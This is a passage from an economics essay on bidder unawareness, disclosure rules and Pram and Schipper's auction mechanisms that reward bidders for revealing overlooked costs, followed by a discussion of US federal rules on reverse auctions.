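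These experiments are better evidence of inattention than of unawareness. Bidders on eBay know that parcels cost money to send, and Hossain and Morgan's listings stated the charge. If asked, nearly all of the bidders could have said that a charge was possible. Their bids suggest that they gave it too little weight, or none.

Stating the charge explicitly would correct both unawareness and inattention, so the effect's disappearance doesn't show which one caused it. A better test would be to state the charge prominently in one auction and then return the same bidders to the ordinary layout. Bidders who had been unaware of shipping charges would now look for them, while inattentive bidders would overlook them again. A seller with one CD earns the same from either mistake, but an auction designer needs to know which it is. A more prominent display corrects inattention, whereas an unaware bidder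 may need an explanation of what the charge is and why it matters.

Competition between sellers may not solve either problem. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* groups "myopic (or unaware)" consumers together and describes a "curse of debiasing". Suppose a printer costs 60 to make and its ink costs 20. One firm sells the printer at 30 and the ink at 50, a rival sells them at 60 and 20, and other ink works in the first firm's printer. If the rival teaches customers to watch the price of ink, those customers will buy the first firm's printer and get ink elsewhere for 20. They pay 50 instead of 80, and the rival gains nothing by educating them.

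### What disclosure rules could require

The least demanding rule requires sellers to answer questions truthfully. Li and Schipper note that in US property sales, the law requires sellers to disclose some issues without being asked and others only when the buyer asks. Ada can use a rule that requires truthful answers because she knows to ask about rights of way, but Cara doesn't, so a rule meant to protect her has to require the seller to disclose them without being asked.

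A fixed list of topics that every seller must address would do this. It would also take away the seller's choice of what to mention, which can itself be revealing. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a principal who offers contracts to an agent who is aware of more than she is. The agent readily tells the principal about possible high costs she has not thought of, but not about possible low ones. A buyer who hears an unprompted warning about costs should therefore ask why the contractor brought it up. If every contractor must address the same list, the buyer can learn only from the answers, not from which topics come up.

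Sellers should have to answer each item on the list, for example with "yes", "no" or "not known", because merely mentioning a possible problem can hurt honest sellers. If all four house bidders read that a neighbour may or may not have a right of way, and put the chance at one in four, they bid 95, even for a house without one. A seller who can show that there is no right of way gets 100. Companies often list risks in their filings without saying how likely they are, which makes investors aware of the risks but doesn't help them weigh them.

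Timing also matters, since buyers in the experiment did worst when they learned of the new feature at the moment of decision. A site could require sellers to post their answers several days before the close and before anyone pays an entry fee, and let bidders withdraw or change their bids if an answer changes. Posting the answers to everyone at once would also remove unawareness rents, which depend on telling only some bidders. For shipping, the simplest remedy is for the site to have bidders bid on the total price, including shipping, and to sort listings by that total.

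None of these duties works if the seller still earns more by staying silent. A seller who knows about the right of way gets 100 from four unaware bidders if she leaves it out and 80 if she discloses it. If she must later pay the buyer 20 for leaving it out, she gains nothing by silence, provided that every buyer notices the omission and claims. If only half do, the payment has to be 40. This liability protects Cara without requiring her to read or understand anything before she bids.

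Liability and lists cover only what the seller or the author of the list has thought of. One bidder alone may know that a neighbour plans to build, or that all houses by the same builder share a fault, and has no reason to tell the others.

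## Running an auction that collects what the bidders are aware of

A buyer who invites firms to bid for a complicated project often knows less about it than the firms do, and cannot ask for designs based on results the buyer has never heard of. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, came across work by the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate how strongly a surface reflects radar, which led to the first stealth aircraft. Lockheed won the military contract in a competition with Northrop in which neither firm saw the other's design.

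Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, ask whether the military should have shown each firm the other's design. Northrop might then have built the aircraft for less, and Lockheed could have received compensation for its idea. They design an auction that works this way, gathering the pooled awareness, meaning everything that at least one participant is aware of, before awarding the contract. In contrast, Li and Schipper's seller already knew every feature of the object and only had to choose which ones to mention.

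### Why bidders keep quiet in an ordinary auction

Suppose Petra and Hugo bid for a lakeside plot in a second-price auction. Petra values it at 2. She knows that the plot may come with fishing rights, which Hugo has never thought of. He values the plot at 1, but would value it at 3 if he were aware of the possible fishing rights.

If Petra says nothing, she wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If she mentions the fishing rights, Hugo bids 3 and wins, and she gets nothing. So she keeps quiet and wins the plot, although Hugo would value it more if he knew about the rights. Pram and Schipper use these values to show that the VCG auction, which is the second-price auction when there is only one object, fails to pool awareness. Both bidders bid truthfully, but Hugo can't learn about the fishing rights from Petra's bid, so his own bid leaves them out.

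### Promising a property instead of an outcome

A designer normally publishes a rule that gives the outcome for every possible combination of bids. A buyer who has never thought of some designs or costs cannot write such a rule. Pram and Schipper instead have her promise a property of the outcome, namely that once everyone has reported, she will choose the option with the highest total value, net of costs, given everything that has come up by then. She also promises to calculate payments by a fixed method.

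Both promises make sense before anyone knows what the options are. In an earlier version of the paper, Pram and Schipper note that a court could check afterwards whether the buyer kept the promise of efficiency. A promise to find the most profitable rules for the buyer would be harder to judge, because those rules depend on her beliefs about the bidders.

### Report, announce, elaborate, stop

Pram and Schipper call their procedures dynamic direct elaboration mechanisms. Their main example is a project with three cost items, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two firms that have each overlooked one of them. The buyer values the finished project at 100.

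1. **Report.** Each firm lists the items it has thought of and what each would cost. Firm 1 reports 23 for *a* and 41 for *b*, a total of 64. Firm 2 reports 38 for *b* and 29 for *c*, a total of 67.
2. **Announcement.** A mediator, who could be the buyer, combines the lists and tells both firms that the items are *a*, *b* and *c*. The announcement doesn't include anyone's prices.
3. **Elaboration.** Each firm must now price every item on the combined list. It can add further items, but its new report has to agree with its old one. Firm 1 prices *c* at 16, which brings its total to 80. Firm 2 prices *a* at 19, which brings its total to 86.
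4. **Stop.** If anyone has added an item, the mediator announces the longer list and the firms elaborate again. When every firm repeats its last report, the procedure ends and the project goes to firm 1, the cheaper of the two.

The announcement raises awareness without giving information, like the remark that a neighbour may or may not have a right of way. In the earlier version, Pram and Schipper give the example of announcing that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded wartime bomb. Firms can then include that risk in their prices.

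An ordinary reverse auction, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, would have compared 64 with 67, although the two totals cover different work. Under second-price rules, firm 1 would have won a contract for 67 and then discovered that the work cost 80. Pooling does not change the winner here, but it would if firm 1's price for *c* were 25. Firm 1's total would then be 89, and firm 2 should build the project.

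### What the payments must achieve

Each participant's payment has three parts:

payment = value of the outcome to everyone else + adjustment + reward.

The adjustment depends on the other participants' reports and on the pooled list, but not on the participant's own costs. The first two parts are the usual VCG payment. The first part plus a participant's own value or cost equals the total that the mediator maximizes, so no firm gains by misstating its costs once the list is fixed.

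The new reward goes to the first participant to report everything on the final pooled list. If participants tie for first, nobody receives it. In the general version, the other participants share the cost of the reward equally.

Pram and Schipper show that rewarding a participant by the amount that her disclosure adds to total value can fail to make her disclose. Suppose Petra values the plot at 3, and Hugo values it at 0 before he hears of the fishing rights and at 2 afterwards. Petra gets the plot for nothing if she keeps quiet, but pays 2 for it if she mentions the rights. Because she gets the plot either way, her disclosure adds nothing to total value and would earn no reward, so she keeps quiet.

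The reward must therefore cover what a person loses by speaking. The mediator cannot observe this loss, so the reward equals the largest loss that speaking could cause under any possible combination of values.

### Why the truth is best at every point

A bidder whose awareness may grow cannot choose a complete plan at the start, so Pram and Schipper require a conditional dominant strategy. This means that at each point in the procedure, given what she is then aware of, no other way of continuing can give her a better result, whatever the others do. The condition must be checked in three situations.

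- **Nobody else has reported everything she has in mind.** If she hides something, she may gain from her rivals' ignorance, but she gives up a reward that is at least as large as that gain.
- **Somebody else reports the same things at the same time.** Her silence would not keep them hidden, and it would make the other participant the only one to qualify for the reward.
- **The mediator has already announced everything she has in mind.** She cannot take anything off the list, so she can only choose what costs to state, and the VCG payment makes the truth best.

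Petra cannot report more than she has thought of, so there are no other cases. This limit also explains why the result does not conflict with a theorem by Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), which shows that efficiency is generally impossible when one participant's value depends on what others know. Petra's report does change Hugo's value, but participants can only understate their awareness, and a large enough reward removes their reason to do so.

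If everyone is truthful, the procedure takes at most three rounds of reports. In the first round, participants reveal everything they are aware of, and in the second they price the combined list. The third only confirms that nobody has anything to add.

### Who pays for the project

Neither firm in the building example earns a reward, because neither had the whole list before the announcement. Three versions of the remaining payments give very different results.

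Pram and Schipper first apply the Clarke mechanism, a form of VCG in which each participant pays for the harm her presence does to the others. Firm 1's work is worth 100 to the others. The standard formula subtracts the most the others could have got if the mediator had ignored firm 1's costs. This is also 100, since firm 1 could then have built the project at no cost to anyone else. So firm 1 receives nothing for work that costs it 80. The project would not go ahead without the buyer, so she pays 80 for the cost it imposes on firm 1, but nobody receives the money.

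A more natural benchmark would be what the others could have achieved without firm 1. Firm 2 would then have built the project for 86, a total gain of 14. Firm 1 receives 100 − 14 = 86, but the buyer still pays only 80, so the mediator is 6 short.

The third version, which Pram and Schipper call the dynamic elaboration reverse second-price auction, closes the gap by charging the buyer the second-lowest total. The buyer also pays any reward.

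| | Clarke version | Comparison without firm 1 | Reverse second-price version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 80 | 80 | 86 |
| Firm 1 receives | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Firm 1's profit | −80 | 6 | 6 |
| Buyer's gain | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Left with the mediator | 80 | −6 | 0 |

Pram and Schipper prove that the Clarke version never runs a deficit, since participants' rewards and contributions cancel out. They conclude that unforeseen problems are not necessarily an excuse for cost overruns. The building example shows that this does little to help a buyer who needs a willing builder. The third version always balances, but it doesn't protect her budget either. Its rules award the project to the cheapest firm whatever the price, so a buyer who valued the project at 84 would still pay 86.

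### Surprise charges

The Clarke version suits sales better because the bidders have no costs to recover. Pram and Schipper prove that if no outcome is worth less than zero to anyone, no participant expects to lose when she joins. She may still lose if somebody mentions something she had not thought of.

Suppose that in the first lakeside example Petra's value could not have been above 2, and that Hugo's could have been as low as 0 before he heard of the fishing rights. Petra could have lost at most 2 by speaking, so her reward is 2. Hugo wins the plot and pays the price of 2 plus her reward, so he spends 4 on a plot worth 3 to him, although he could see no way to lose when he joined. Someone like Dan, who suspects there are things he has not thought of, might refuse to take part.

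In the reverse second-price version, sellers never contribute to rewards, and the winner receives at least its own cost. Pram and Schipper prove that no seller can lose money, even after a surprise.

### How large the reward can get

Suppose firm 1 alone knows a new way of laying foundations and can build a project for 80. Firm 2 expects to spend 95, but would spend only 78 if it knew the method. If firm 1 keeps quiet, it wins, receives 95 and earns 15. If it reveals the method, firm 2 wins and receives 80. A reward of 15 would make firm 1 willing to reveal it, but the buyer doesn't know this figure. If costs could lie anywhere between 60 and 100, a firm could earn up to 40 by keeping quiet, so the rules set the reward at 40. The buyer then pays 120 in total for a project that is worth 100 to her. In an ordinary reverse auction she would have paid 95.

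The procedure has worked as intended, since the project now costs 78 to build instead of 80. But even with a reward of exactly 15, the buyer would still pay 95. At that reward, she saves money only if the method brings at least two other firms' costs below 80. Assuming a narrower range of costs makes the reward smaller, but Pram and Schipper point out that firms may then have a reason to hide what they are aware of if actual costs fall outside the range.

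The reward also has to grow with each useful thing a firm reveals. Otherwise, a firm that knows two could mention one, collect the reward and keep the other to itself. In this example, the formula sets the reward at 80 for two and 400 for ten. A buyer with a limited budget would do better to offer a modest fixed prize for each useful suggestion and accept that firms with a lot to lose will stay silent.

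The buyer may not need to offer a prize for pointing out overlooked costs. A firm that has noticed a cost its rivals have missed wants them to hear about it, because they will then ask for more. A free public channel for questions and warnings before the bidding should therefore bring out many of these costs. She does have to pay for ideas that would lower rivals' costs.

Prizes also encourage useless suggestions. In Pram and Schipper's *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (2025), two bidders value an object at 1 and 2. The first adds to his report that there may or may not be life on Mars. This affects nobody's value, but he receives 1 for being the first to mention it, and the winner pays 2 instead of 1. The appendix offers a modified version of the mechanism that rewards a point only if it changes the possible outcomes or somebody's value for one of them.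 Somebody then has to judge which points matter, and a point that seems irrelevant alone may matter once combined with another. A remark that the building site was once a dairy might seem irrelevant until a second firm mentions that old dairies often had underground tanks.

### A reason to hold back

The proof that truthful reporting is best applies to a firm that believes it has thought of everything. A firm that suspects it has missed something can sometimes gain by delaying part of its report. In the building example, both firms first reported the full list in the second round, so neither earned a reward. Suppose firm 1 had first reported only *b*, leaving out *a*. The announcement would have listed *b* and *c*. Firm 1 could then have reported *a*, *b* and *c* one round before firm 2 could, and collected the reward for the full list.

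Firm 1 cannot plan this if it has never suspected that something like *c* might come up. But a firm that has been through the procedure several times will have seen rivals mention things it had missed. If both firms keep holding back, the procedure stops after they have both repeated *b*, and nobody mentions *a* or *c*. Pram and Schipper leave the case of bidders who suspect they are missing something to later work, but they note that such bidders would still be willing to take part in the reverse second-price version.

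### Other conditions

The theorems assume private values, which in procurement means that a firm's cost for an item does not depend on what other firms know about it. This is reasonable for wages and equipment, but less so for work like removing polluted soil, where one firm's survey would change every firm's estimate. Reporting costs truthfully is then no longer a dominant strategy, even after the firms have pooled their awareness.

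The theorems also assume that participants value money the same way whatever the amount and can pay what they owe. Hugo's surprise charge would be a larger problem if he had borrowed to buy the plot.

The proof considers only one participant changing her own reports, so it does not cover firms that cooperate. The proof for the VCG auction has the same limit, and false-name bids get around it. Suppose two firms know about the new foundations. If both mention the method in the first round, neither gets a reward. If they agree that one will keep quiet for a round, the other collects 40 from the buyer, and they can share it.

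Firms in the model also know their costs for a new item as soon as they hear of it. Pram and Schipper acknowledge that working out these costs may take considerable effort, and plan to study this next. A buyer can allow for that effort by leaving several weeks between the announcement and the final prices, and perhaps by paying for surveys.

An advertising auction that runs millions of times a day is too fast for rounds of written reports. A platform could instead ask advertisers once what they are aware of in a whole category of advertising and publish the answers. But an advertiser who revealed, for instance, that a neglected kind of data predicts sales would lose her advantage in every later auction, so a reward based on one auction would be far too small. The procedure suits slower online sales better, such as those of houses, boats or building contracts, where a site could spend a week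 collecting what bidders are aware of, publish it all and then take sealed bids.

### Other ways of getting people to speak

Pram and Schipper compare their work with a procurement model by Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in which a buyer faces two firms that may have noticed flaws in her design. Correcting a flaw costs both firms the same known amount, and an industry expert verifies it. These assumptions make the problem easier, because the expert screens out irrelevant points and the equal cost means that mentioning a flaw doesn't change which firm is cheaper. The new foundations do not fit this model because they help one firm more than the other.

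Pram and Schipper also question Herweg and Schmidt's method. Herweg and Schmidt find an efficient procedure for firms that are aware of the same things, and they argue that a related procedure gives the same results when awareness differs. Pram and Schipper reply that an equilibrium with unaware players should be checked against what each player expects at each point, since expectations change as awareness grows.

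Evan Piermont's iterated revelation (2025) is a procedure for a decision maker who deals with a single expert. In each round, the expert chooses whether to reveal a new possibility. The decision maker takes it into account and proposes a new contract, which the expert can accept or reject. Pram and Schipper report that Piermont shows this can lead to efficient results. The procedure resembles a negotiation with fixed rules and would suit a buyer who has already chosen a contractor.

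Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a principal who wants the best contract for herself, not the most efficient one. Her agent readily mentions possible high costs but not possible low ones, and the menu of contracts she offers may not give him enough reason to reveal what he knows. Pram and Schipper's procedure overcomes this by paying for disclosure, but a buyer who mainly wants a low bill may prefer to remain unaware of some ideas.

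### Auctions or negotiation

Pram and Schipper argue that buyers and contractors can exchange ideas within an auction. Many economists think that buyers should negotiate complex contracts instead, and Pram and Schipper cite Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), among others, for the view that negotiation makes better use of contractors' expertise and that an auction may stifle the exchange of ideas. They agree that this exchange matters. Buyers already request information and proposals before they choose a supplier, and Pram and Schipper add a payment that gives firms a reason to answer fully.

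A 2003 study for the US Department of Defense by Alper and Boning found that auctions work best for standard, well-specified goods. Even so, the Navy saved a lot of money by auctioning some complex, custom-made equipment, such as devices that keep ships a safe distance from piers.

Pram and Schipper offer proofs and small examples, not data, so they show that an auction can pool expertise but not that it would work better than negotiation in practice. A buyer who negotiates with one firm learns only what that firm has thought of. But she can keep talking to it after work starts, when the firm may find something in the ground that no bidder had in mind, whereas Pram and Schipper's procedure ends when the contract is awarded.

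In the *Construction Consensus Procurement Improvement Act of 2021*, the U.S. Congress prohibited reverse auctions for complex, specialized or substantial design and construction services bought by the government. The ban applies only above a threshold for small purchases, and the Act requires a rule defining the services it covers (Federal Register, 2024). The American Subcontractors Association's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Bans the Use of Reverse Auctions* (2024), which describes a proposal despite its title, gives the threshold as $250,000 and says that below it officials could use a reverse auction only if market research supported one.

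The Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA published the proposal in the Federal Register on August 29, 2024 (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2024), and invited comments until October 28. A separate rule with general guidance on reverse auctions took effect the same day. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket FAR Case 2023-003*, an unofficial record, listed the proposal but no final rule. A buyer planning a federal construction project should check whether the agencies have issued one since.

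The Act describes a reverse auction as one in which sellers bid down the price. Firms in Pram and Schipper's procedure describe the work, price it and wait for the result, without undercutting each other. Whether the ban would cover the procedure depends on how the final rule defines a reverse auction.
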